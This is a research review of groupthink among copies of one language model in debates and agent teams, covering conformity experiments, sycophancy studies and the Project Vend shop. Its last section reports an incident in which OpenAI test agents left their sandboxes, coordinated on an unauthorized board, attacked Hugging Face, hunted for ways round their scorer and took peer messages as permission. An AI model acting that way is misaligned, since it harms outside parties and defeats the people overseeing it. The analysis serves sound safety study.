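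Outside pressure can also push a group into the trap. The researchers added agents that never changed their position to a group of 50 copies, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents moved the group to the opposite position, where it stayed after they were removed. On renewable energy, the group recovered even from 225. In some cases, stubborn agents tipped a group while making up less than 10% of it.

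The paper calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what its copies would choose together from an even start. This is a narrow sense of the word, since on a contested political question, or a choice between cats and dogs, the group's final position isn't necessarily worse than the model's own. The finding still matters for safety testing, because someone who examined the copies from a balanced start would predict the wrong outcome.

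The prediction fails even for a model with no lean. With h = 0 and β above 1, an evenly split group drifts one way by chance and then reinforces that drift until almost all copies agree, although each is neutral when asked alone. De Marzo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Flint and colleagues in which interaction amplified, suppressed or reversed the biases of individual models.

Different models can start with the same lean. Across the 100 opinion pairs, most pairs of models tended to lean the same way, and models from the same family did so more strongly. The researchers attribute this to overlapping training text and similar training goals. These correlations concern opinions, so they don't measure how often different models make the same factual mistake.

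### Temperature and biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a similar formula but took sampling temperature as the main source of randomness. Each peer that a copy reads adds a pull of strength λ, and temperature T divides the total. The paper predicts that a small lean grows into a group norm once

λ × (number of peers read) / T

exceeds about 1. In debates with only a few copies, the jump at the threshold becomes a gradual rise.

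Okawa tested this with groups of up to 11 copies, using models such as GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. In one task, the copies chose between the symbols O and I. In another, they read a short scenario and assigned a task to Jane or John. Neither task had a right answer, so any strong agreement reflected a bias. Okawa also raised the score of one option's token to see how large a nudge the group needed to agree. At low temperature, even a weak nudge produced near-complete agreement, while at high temperature the copies stayed divided.

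Two more realistic tasks followed the same pattern. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the others' portfolios and revised their own over seven rounds. At temperatures below 0.5 they quickly converged on US stocks, and returns fell. In the second, panels of six GPT-3.5 copies or six GPT-4 copies compared a chatbot answer written by GPT-3.5 with one written by GPT-4 and judged which was better. At low temperature, the GPT-3.5 panels settled on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's answers and agreed less with human judges.

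The investment result is weak evidence about the quality of the decisions. US companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value, so a portfolio weighted toward them isn't obviously biased. The returns cover only five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, which Okawa acknowledges is short. The judging task is stronger evidence because it includes human judgments for comparison.

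A more general problem is that lowering the temperature increases agreement even among copies that never see each other's answers. A copy that picks O over I 55% of the time at temperature 1 will pick O 73% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 88% at 0.1, because temperature divides the difference between the two options' scores.

Okawa fitted the formula to how groups changed from round to round. The estimated pull toward peers was strongest for DeepSeek V3 and also positive for Llama. It was negative for the GPT variants, meaning that their copies moved slightly away from the others once their lean was taken into account. Yet GPT-4.1 nano is one of the models whose copies reached near-complete agreement at low temperature. If the estimate is right, the copies' own lean and the sharper sampling must explain most of that agreement.

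The changes from round to round are better evidence of influence. In both realistic tasks, the bias grew within the first one or two rounds of exchange, although the temperature stayed the same. But the prompts told each copy to "revise and improve" its answer based on others' opinions, and there was no control in which copies revised without seeing those opinions. We therefore can't tell how much of the growth came from reading peers and how much from revising.

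The studies also disagree about temperature. De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial difference in P(m) between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0, although Okawa's formula implies that the majority force should be five times as strong at 0.2. The difference may arise because De Marzo and colleagues gave the agents new random names and swapped the option labels during a run. These prompt changes, which temperature doesn't affect, may have caused much of the randomness in the copies' choices.

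The formula also overstates the effect of adding peers. If each added peer contributed a constant pull, as the formula assumes, the majority force would have been about 25 times as strong in groups of 500 as in groups of 20, but in the opinion study it was slightly stronger at most. The formula may still be a fair approximation for panels of three to eleven copies.

### Questions with a right answer

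When a question has a right answer, knowing it acts like a lean toward it. If a model knows the answer well, its copies should converge on it even when most of them start out wrong. If the model is unsure, the copies may settle on whichever answer happened to be more common at first. If the model's usual answer is wrong, the copies lean toward the wrong answer, and a correct majority among the first answers can be lost.

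A model can know the right answer and still give it up when a single peer disagrees. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports that, on average across 23 models, one wrong peer led models to adopt its answer in 11.2% to 42.5% of the cases in which they should have kept their own, depending on the test.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-ups to the *Science Advances* study, one on incorrect answers and one on unsafe values. They suggest that models adopt both through the same tendency to follow the majority.

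In quiz panels such as Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten Qwen copies, however, much of the agreement exists before the copies communicate, and it can grow when each copy privately revises its answer. Shared errors and a second attempt explain more of the agreement there than influence does. The opposite is true of the groups choosing between k and z, which began evenly split and had only one another's choices to go on.

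This difference is also relevant to whether more capable models are at greater risk. In both studies by De Marzo and his co-authors, more capable models tended to follow majorities more closely, and the second paper warns that collective misalignment will probably get worse as models improve. But in the quiz experiments of Soffer and colleagues, larger models gave way to wrong peers less often. The two results are compatible if a capable model relies on its own knowledge when it has some and otherwise follows the majority closely. On opinions, De Marzo's second study found no consistent relationship between model size and the strength of the lean. The larger model leaned slightly more than the smaller one in the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, but much less in Qwen2.5. A larger Qwen2.5 model is therefore more exposed to a majority, because it follows the group more strongly and has a weaker preference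 of its own.

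## Does an agreeable character cause groupthink among copies?

A copy may adopt its peers' answer for any of several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. Researchers' explanations fall into three groups.

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model that learned to agree with users may also agree with its own copies. If so, panels of copies should perform worse when the model flatters users more.

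Another explanation is that a copy may have so little confidence in its answer that a peer, a user or a request to think again can change it. If so, the source of the pressure should make little difference.

The last possible cause is overcounting. A copy may sensibly treat its peers' answers as evidence but count copies of the same model as independent sources. If so, we would expect it to respond to its peers' reasons and to how many of them agree, and to go wrong mainly where the copies share errors.

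All three can happen at once. For copies of one model, there is currently better evidence for weak answers and overcounting than for carry-over, which is supported mostly by correlations and by experiments with users.

### Scoring agreement between agents

Yao and colleagues make the most direct case for carry-over. They ran debates among two or three agents, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and the CommonsenseQA validation set. For debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, they measured the share that did not end with every agent giving the right answer, which they call the disagreement collapse rate.

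This measure is much broader than the collapse rate in Li and colleagues' counts. If two of three copies start out right and nobody changes an answer, the vote is right throughout, but Yao and colleagues still count a disagreement collapse. They also count one when two copies, one right and one wrong, both keep their answers.

| Panel and test | One agent alone | Panel after debate | Disagreement collapse rate |
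|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| 3 Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| 2 Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 3 Llama, CommonsenseQA | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 |
| 2 Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| 3 Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 |
| 2 Llama, MMLU-Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| 3 Llama, MMLU-Pro | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 |

All figures are percentages, and the first two columns show accuracy. Three copies of Qwen failed to agree on the right answer in almost a third of the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, yet their accuracy was 5.6 points higher than a single agent's. A high disagreement collapse rate therefore doesn't mean the debate did harm. But the comparison doesn't include a plain vote on the first answers, so the gain doesn't show that the debate helped.

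To link these failures to sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the debaters from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, the ratings correlated at 0.902 with how often a debater abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. The paper uses this correlation to explain disagreement collapse, although it wasn't calculated from the disagreement collapse rate.

The correlation may be partly circular. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was instructed to look for signs of sycophancy, defined as changing a response to match other agents without independent reasoning. In a debate between two agents, one that drops a right answer has usually switched to the other's answer, in which case both measures count the same event. The judge could also often work out the right answer itself, which may have led it to rate the reasoning behind switches to wrong answers as less independent.

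Every debater was also one of only two models, so the data are less varied than a correlation across many settings suggests. A better check would also rate switches from wrong to right, with the answers hidden from the judge. If those switches scored as high, the score would mostly measure switching.

Yao and colleagues also tested debates in which a separate judge agent picks the final answer. With two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, adding a judge raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% and cut the disagreement collapse rate from 81.7% to 41.3%. Some of that drop follows from the definition, since a judge always picks an answer and so leaves no disagreement open. The judges' sycophancy ratings correlated less strongly (0.639) with how often they chose wrongly.

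### Turning agreeableness up and down

Yao and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence, because they set the debaters' agreeableness in advance. They used system prompts to give each debater one of eight personas or none, which makes 45 possible pairings of two copies. The personas ranged from level 1, a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to level 8, a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers.

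With two copies of Qwen on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87% across all 45 pairings of personas. The lowest score came from two peacemakers. Without personas, the copies scored 83.62%, so the best pairing gained a quarter of a point and the worst lost 1.6 points. The whole range amounts to 23 of the validation set's 1,221 questions. Some gap between the best and worst of 45 runs would appear even if personas had no effect.

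Personas mattered more when Qwen debated Llama. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranged from 78.95% to 82.06%, and two troublemakers got the best result. The largest gap, 5.9 points, was in a Llama–Qwen debate on MMLU-Pro. Across the experiments, the best line-ups often combined a peacemaker with a troublemaker. Yao and colleagues conclude that some agreeableness is useful. This makes sense, since a debater that never yields can't adopt a correct answer from its peer.

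The effect among copies is probably small because two copies of a model that is right about 85% of the time already agree on most questions, which leaves few disagreements for a persona to influence. A system prompt is also an imperfect substitute for a trained character, because it may change a model's tone more than its judgment. Even so, if agreeableness were the main cause of wrong answers in these panels, telling both copies to put harmony above accuracy should have lowered accuracy by more than 1.6 points, and telling them to be independent should have raised it by more than a quarter of a point.

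### A wrong user in the discussion

A user's mistake can also enter a discussion directly. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave six models an MMLU question and a user's claim that a wrong option was correct. They used two Llama models and four Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged the claim alone, then read the others' verdicts and could revise its own over several rounds.

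Accuracy fell as the discussion went on. The smaller models changed their verdicts most often, and the two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, also had disproportionate influence on the others. Whether the models persuaded one another is less certain, because the prompt repeated the user's claim in every round, and no models revised their answers privately to show the effect of repetition alone. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that more turns, more feedback and more chances to revise made models more sycophantic, and that accuracy fell by 6.3 points on average when models were pressured toward a false answer. So some of the decline would probably have happened without peers.

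Kasprova and colleagues then tested warning agents about their peers' sycophancy. They measured how often each model sided with a wrong user on separate questions, sorted the models into four levels of sycophancy, and showed every agent its peers' levels. The majority's final accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, and the smallest Llama model gained 22 points. The rankings worked better than random labels. They also reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama's share of the influence on the smallest Llama from 21% to 10%. In a later poster, Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14% on 15 subjects that they had not used to design the rankings.

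However, the user was wrong on every question, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Labels that discredit peers who agree with users push a panel toward rejection, and the experiment can't show whether the rankings would also make panels reject users who are right. The method also wouldn't work among copies, because they would all receive the same score. The results are good evidence that sycophancy toward a user can harm a mixed group, but little evidence of how copies affect each other.

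### Models before and after training

Zhu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four open models. A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests. In all four, the tuned version conformed less to scripted peers, by a wide margin in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and by a small one in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. If training for helpfulness taught models to give way, the tuned versions should have conformed more.

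The fall in conformity after tuning is weaker evidence against carry-over than it looks. In a transcript where six participants have chosen B, a base model may write B because it continues the pattern. Tuning could add some deference but remove more of this copying, so conformity would still fall overall. Tuning also combines several kinds of training, only some of which reward pleasing people. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that rewards for cooperation may generalise into deference toward any group, but doesn't test this. It found that models deferred more to answers credited to human experts than to those credited to other language models.

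Later training can make a model more or less sycophantic toward users. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) measured how often models agreed with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. Llama 3.1 70B agreed 39% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, agreed 3.5% of the time. Zephyr, a chat model made by further training Mistral 7B on preferences between replies, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as its starting point. When Pandey trained two small models to prefer replies that did not defer to wrong users, their rates fell from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%.

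These figures allow a rough test of whether sycophancy toward users carries over to panels of models. Llama 3.3 hardly ever agreed with a wrong user in Pandey's test, yet two copies of it had the highest disagreement collapse rate of any panel in Yao and colleagues' debates. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, but abandoned only 9.2% of its right answers when faced with six wrong peers in Weng and colleagues' experiment. The questions, prompts and measures all differ, so this doesn't rule out a link between the two tendencies, but it does suggest that a low sycophancy score with users doesn't ensure good behaviour in a panel. Running both Llama versions through the same live panels, with private revision as a control, would be a much cleaner test.

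### Does one mechanism produce both?

Pandey also looked for the mechanism inside the models. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of them. In 12 open models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they behaved when a user's stated answer was right or wrong. A second ranking used true and false statements with no user involved. In the median model, 67% of the top heads on one list were also on the other.

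Switching off the shared attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's error and agrees anyway. If copies of a model agreed with each other's errors in a similar way, the result would be close to groupthink.

The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A model that judges statements just as well without these heads doesn't need them to tell true from false, although they respond to the difference. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% with and without the heads, the score expected from guessing on a balanced true-or-false test. In the 70-billion-parameter models, disabling the heads did not reliably increase sycophancy, and Pandey relied on other interventions there. Questions of opinion involved many of the same heads, but the signal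 these heads wrote was unrelated to the one for factual errors.

Most importantly for copies, every test involved one user and one turn, with no peers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that flattery and pressure to agree with a group mainly shifted different internal signals, so a mechanism found with a single user may not explain agreement in a panel.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied how peers affect a model's answers. It used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model first answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. As it did, the researchers decoded its internal state into words to check whether the original middle step (Spain) was among the 100 strongest candidates.

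In models that had given in, the original middle step appeared there more often than an unrelated control. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the signal for that step restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

The result resembles Asch's finding that some subjects went along with the group while privately disagreeing. Ni and Zou call it a represented premise, not a belief. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone while writing "Rome", and the same models also represented the intermediate step behind the peers' answer. The researchers first tried to read the model's own answer directly, but that failed a basic check. When an instruction forced a model to report a different letter, the readout did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases. So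 a trace of the original reasoning survives the switch, but it isn't clear that anything in the model still favours the original answer.

### Social stakes without a right answer

A model has less reason to treat its peers as sources of information when a question has no right answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1, that a group of 20 was voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several of its colleagues preferred the other. The researchers then varied the social stakes while keeping the colleagues' opinions the same.

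Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous, and five did when the prompt also said that the vote would affect later evaluations. GPT-5.1 conformed hardly any more with a public ballot alone, but much more when the prompt mentioned evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B conformed little under any condition. Five models also conformed more when the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room and knew its colours and lighting, which is a sensible reason to follow them.

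This is the clearest evidence that something other than information can move a model toward a group, and it parallels the drop in conformity when Asch let subjects write their answers privately. But the researchers had to state the stakes in the prompt, and a model may treat "your vote will affect your evaluation" as a hint about what the prompt's writer wants, much like an instruction. Copies in an ordinary debate receive no such hint. The fruit preference was also assigned, so the model wasn't giving up a conclusion it had reached itself.

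*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tests newer models as auditors who must settle an estimate under pressure from a partner in the firm, a peer or the client. The peer moved the judgment in 11 of 12 model settings, and an outside reviewer from another firm moved it as much. Pressure from the client did not push GPT-6, Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet toward leniency in any trial. Under pressure from the partner, GPT-6 and Opus moved only when the partner wanted a more conservative estimate.

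If the models had a general wish to please, we would expect the client to have had more success persuading them. The models seem to have distinguished between people whose opinion counts as evidence and people with an interest in the outcome, as auditing standards require. Loyalty to the group is an unlikely explanation, since a reviewer from another firm had as much effect as a colleague. The study concerns estimates where some judgment is legitimate, so moving toward a peer's estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake.

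### Answers that give way to anything

In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer. When the researchers replaced that answer with a note that it had been submitted, the rate rose to 89%. The weights, questions and peers were the same in both cases, so the model's character can't have changed, and most of its resistance must have come from rereading its own answer.

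The researchers kept only facts for which the model could also complete each of the two steps separately, so its correct answers were not lucky guesses. A model can evidently know something and still be easily swayed when other answers fill its context. Copies in a debate normally see their own previous replies, which probably protects them. A system that shortens or summarises old messages to save space could remove that protection without anyone noticing.

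Who is speaking also seems to matter less than one might expect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested how five models that handle both images and text respond to pressure to change their answers. On average, a bare statement of the wrong answer changed the models' answers 57.9% of the time, an appeal to authority 45.1% and an appeal to social consensus 39.8%. If models were giving way mainly to please a group, the appeal to consensus should have worked better than the bare statement. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a general readiness to change answers predicted collapse in their debates, but extra deference to a reported majority did not.

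Weakness alone doesn't explain which wrong answers the models switch to. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, four peers who all gave the same wrong answer reversed 22.8% of the models' right answers on MMLU. In 83.6% of those reversals, the models switched to the peers' answer, compared with an expected rate of about a third if they had picked evenly among the three wrong options.

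### Sensible weighing, counted too often

Much of this behaviour is what we would expect from an agent that treats its peers' views as evidence. The 23 models in *Conformity Mitigations* shifted further toward their peers when the peers gave a reason. They became more suspicious when peers only claimed to be confident, whereas the older and smaller models that Zhu and colleagues tested followed confident peers more. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's frontier models also followed a group toward words close to their own choice but ignored it when it named distant ones.

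Treating peers' judgments as evidence becomes a problem when the peers are copies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of one model judge their teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Using the language model's accuracy and a model of how hard each teammate was to judge, the paper predicted that all three observers would be wrong together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. The copies mostly failed together because they found the same cases hard.

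Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how well current models allow for such overlap. The model read six reports, three from each of two sources, about whether a hidden fact was true or false. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly reports from the same source shared their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies), and put these numbers in the prompt. They could therefore calculate the correct probability for every case.

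The table shows how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get, and how sure a reader who started at 50% should be after reading them. The last column follows from the weights.

| Shared error | Worth in independent reports | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

A reader who treats three exact copies as independent is 86% confident when only 65% confidence is warranted. Even moderate overlap removes most of the value of the second and third reports.

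Shao and colleagues compared four models' answers with and without an instruction to count each source only once. This instruction discards good evidence when the reports are independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 cases, and their squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction itself produces almost exactly that much error, which implies that both models' answers were nearly perfect without it.

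The other two models were less exact. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 got worse when reports were independent, but its squared error fell by 0.030 when they were exact copies. Its root-mean-square error on exact copies without the instruction must therefore have been at least 17 points, as one would expect if it was overcounting. GPT-6 Luna applied the rule exactly in only 165 of the 744 independent cases but still improved slightly.

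The strongest models can therefore combine evidence very well when they have information about how reliable and independent it is. A copy in a debate lacks that information. It sees two or nine peers with the same answer and has to guess how much weight to give their agreement. So a panel can converge on an error even if each copy reasons well about what it has read, and training a model to be less agreeable wouldn't provide the missing information.

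### What developers ask of copies

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to treat other agents roughly as colleagues, briefing them properly and extending reasonable good faith, but also raising disagreements and staying appropriately guarded. If the agents around Claude, including copies of itself, drift toward something harmful, deceptive or contrary to the wishes of the people they work for, the constitution says Claude should not go along with them and should bring the matter to a human where it can.

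This rule is aimed at misconduct more than at honest mistakes. Three copies that talk each other into a wrong answer on a science question are not obviously drifting toward harm or deception. The request to raise disagreements is more relevant, but it doesn't help a copy that has already changed its mind because it counted two peers' answers as independent evidence.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give authority to instructions from developers and users, but by default none to quoted text or tool outputs, which the model should treat as information. The Spec's rule against sycophancy is about users. Debate software often puts peers' answers in the user's turn, where a model may have trouble telling a peer's opinion from a user's. Ni and Zou tested four models, and only Llama 3.1 8B received its peers' statements this way. It gave in on 90% of questions, compared with 8% to 39% for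 the others. Its prompt also differed in other ways, and it is an older model, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repeating the test on one model, with the same peer answers placed once in the user's turn and once in a tool's output, would show whether the position matters.

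## What has been seen when copies work together outside quizzes?

When copies of one model run a business or work on a project for days, there is no answer key, and observers have to work out from the transcripts why the copies agreed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "monoculture collapse" for failures that similar models share and "conformity bias" for agents reinforcing one another's errors. Copies may also behave alike simply because they have the same instructions and goal.

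### One Claude managing another

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a Claude model named Claudius. The shop lost money in its first phase, partly because Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and added a manager named Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

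Seymour refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. Claudius's tools and instructions also improved during this phase, and staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so the figures don't show how much of the change was due to Seymour.

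Seymour could have approved 89% of the requests without deferring to Claudius. Claudius presumably asked for approval only when it was inclined to be generous, and Seymour, which had the same weights, would tend to find the same requests reasonable. Anthropic suspects that many of the models' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. That is agreeableness toward the customers who benefited, and it doesn't show that Seymour was trying to please Claudius. Having a fresh copy judge the same requests without knowing that another agent had made them would help to separate deference from shared judgment.

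In another case, an engineer asked to lock in a price now for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Neither copy saw a problem, and Seymour proposed terms for 400 pounds. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. This looks like a shared blind spot rather than one copy persuading the other, since neither had raised a doubt.

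A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and Anthropic thinks it helped partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Anthropic also had more success making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them than giving it a manager. A price check adds information that neither copy has, unlike a second opinion from the same model.

### Praise that escalates

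Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had been chatting all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour celebrated a rise from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius called this perfect and repeated the claims as a list of metrics.

Anthropic notes the resemblance to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" in the system card for its Claude 4 models, the document that reports its tests of them. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The name refers to a drift toward spiritual, euphoric language in long conversations between two Claudes.

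Both copies in such a conversation tend toward the same style, and each message becomes context for the next. A small lean grew similarly in the opinion groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, but here neither copy has an answer to abandon. A shared habit that the copies reinforce in each other explains the drift better than conformity does. Claudius's reply looks sycophantic because it endorsed an absurd claim without checking it, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Claudius doubted the claim and went along anyway.

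More forceful prompting eventually stopped the all-night chats, so they depended at least partly on instructions. To measure how much each copy contributed, researchers could pair Claude with a scripted partner that always replies plainly, and with a different model. If Claude still drifted with the scripted partner, its own tendency would be enough to explain the behaviour.

### A message board shared by copies

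A much larger group formed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many left their test environment and found one another through an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

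Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day as their report.

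Other writers have called the episode a case of group psychology, as in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack*. Soffer and colleagues cite the two reports as evidence of a shared group identity among the agents and "strong pressure to conform" to the group's norms. The transcripts contain examples of all of this, but they also show agents arguing, refusing and pursuing their own scores.

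### Why the agents joined

On 11 July, after one agent had shown that an early step of the attack worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. The discovery gave every agent a reason to join at the same moment, so the rise could look like a cascade even if the agents weren't copying one another.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the peak hour. An agent could have several reasons.

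| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or earlier attempts in private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

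The researchers didn't check the sorting in detail. If it is accurate, most agents joined because the attack might help them pass their own test, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. Their wish to cheat therefore didn't come from the group, but the group gave them a target and the means to reach it. Peers also made some agents feel freer to continue. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

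Agents could also behave alike without influencing each other. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. This time the convention spread, and Wijk and colleagues traced an agent that looked at an existing mailbox and copied it. An observer who saw only the finished mailboxes could not tell which were invented independently and which were copied.

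The agent that started the main board made a related mistake. When others began to post, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective. It seems to have taken the results of its own message for independent discoveries, much as B in the fence example counted C's mistake twice.

### A false belief that lasted and one that didn't

Within hours of finding the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't rely on this method because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways around this check, but OpenAI's scorer had no such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they could already produce.

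The belief came from a public research paper about the test, which describes such a check. The agent that started the board passed the belief on in its notes to a newer copy with the same task, which then directed hundreds of agents based on it. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to this coordinator. Agreement among so many agents added little evidence, because they drew on the same paper and on one another's notes. But groupthink is too strong a word, because the belief was a reasonable inference from the paper and it isn't clear that any agent had a reason to doubt it.

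The group handled a different theory much better. The agents' virtual computers sometimes restarted, and an early theory was that memory errors were the cause. It lost support when other agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. Later, an agent used very little data to predict when the next wave of restarts would come and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction failed, and others quickly pointed this out.

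The difference probably comes from what the agents could check. Each could compare a theory about restarts with its own experience, but to test the belief about the scorer, an agent had to submit its answer, which ended its run before it could tell the others the result. The copies corrected an error when their experiences differed and kept one when they all depended on the same source, which fits the pattern in the quiz experiments.

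### Pressure, permission and refusal

The clearest cases of social pressure involved experiments that could ruin an agent's own task but give the others information. Some agents looked for volunteers who had little of their working budget left. One agent agreed, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay by two hours. A peer told it to honour its commitment, arguing that its score was already lost and the result would save hundreds. The agent wrote that its gut was against it, "Yet continuity and fairness says go", and appears to have gone ahead.

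Another agent still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to sacrifice its run. It agreed, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero". Both agents believed the scorer would reject them for having seen the answer illegitimately, so they thought they had little to lose. This was the same false belief about transcripts, and it made the pressure more persuasive.

Agents also took messages from peers as permission. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it thought it should not run unauthorized code on outside systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent went ahead, writing that authorization had arrived. One message was enough, so deference to apparent authority explains this better than conformity to a majority.

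The same deference sometimes held agents back. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent because the email might count as social engineering. It dropped the idea after a peer vetoed it. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

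Calling the agents a "collective" overstates how strong their group norms were. The agents developed rules about who could change shared files and when others had to wait. One agent looked for precedents and announced a countdown before it overrode such a rule. But another gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, and some ignored requests to pause.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. The incident partly fits this, since individual scruples seldom stopped the attack. But a group can also fail without any agent conforming to the others, as in Anderson's example of a hacking group that split a campaign among sub-agents to get past a model's safeguards.

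### What a comparison would need

Neither report has a control group for the effect of peers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but Wijk and colleagues studied those that had used the board, and they had no matching set of agents that faced the same impossible tasks alone. The agents also shared a goal and a training history. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training in which agents were supposed to work together. An agent with that training might accept assignments from a stranger on a message board because it has learned to treat them as part of its task.

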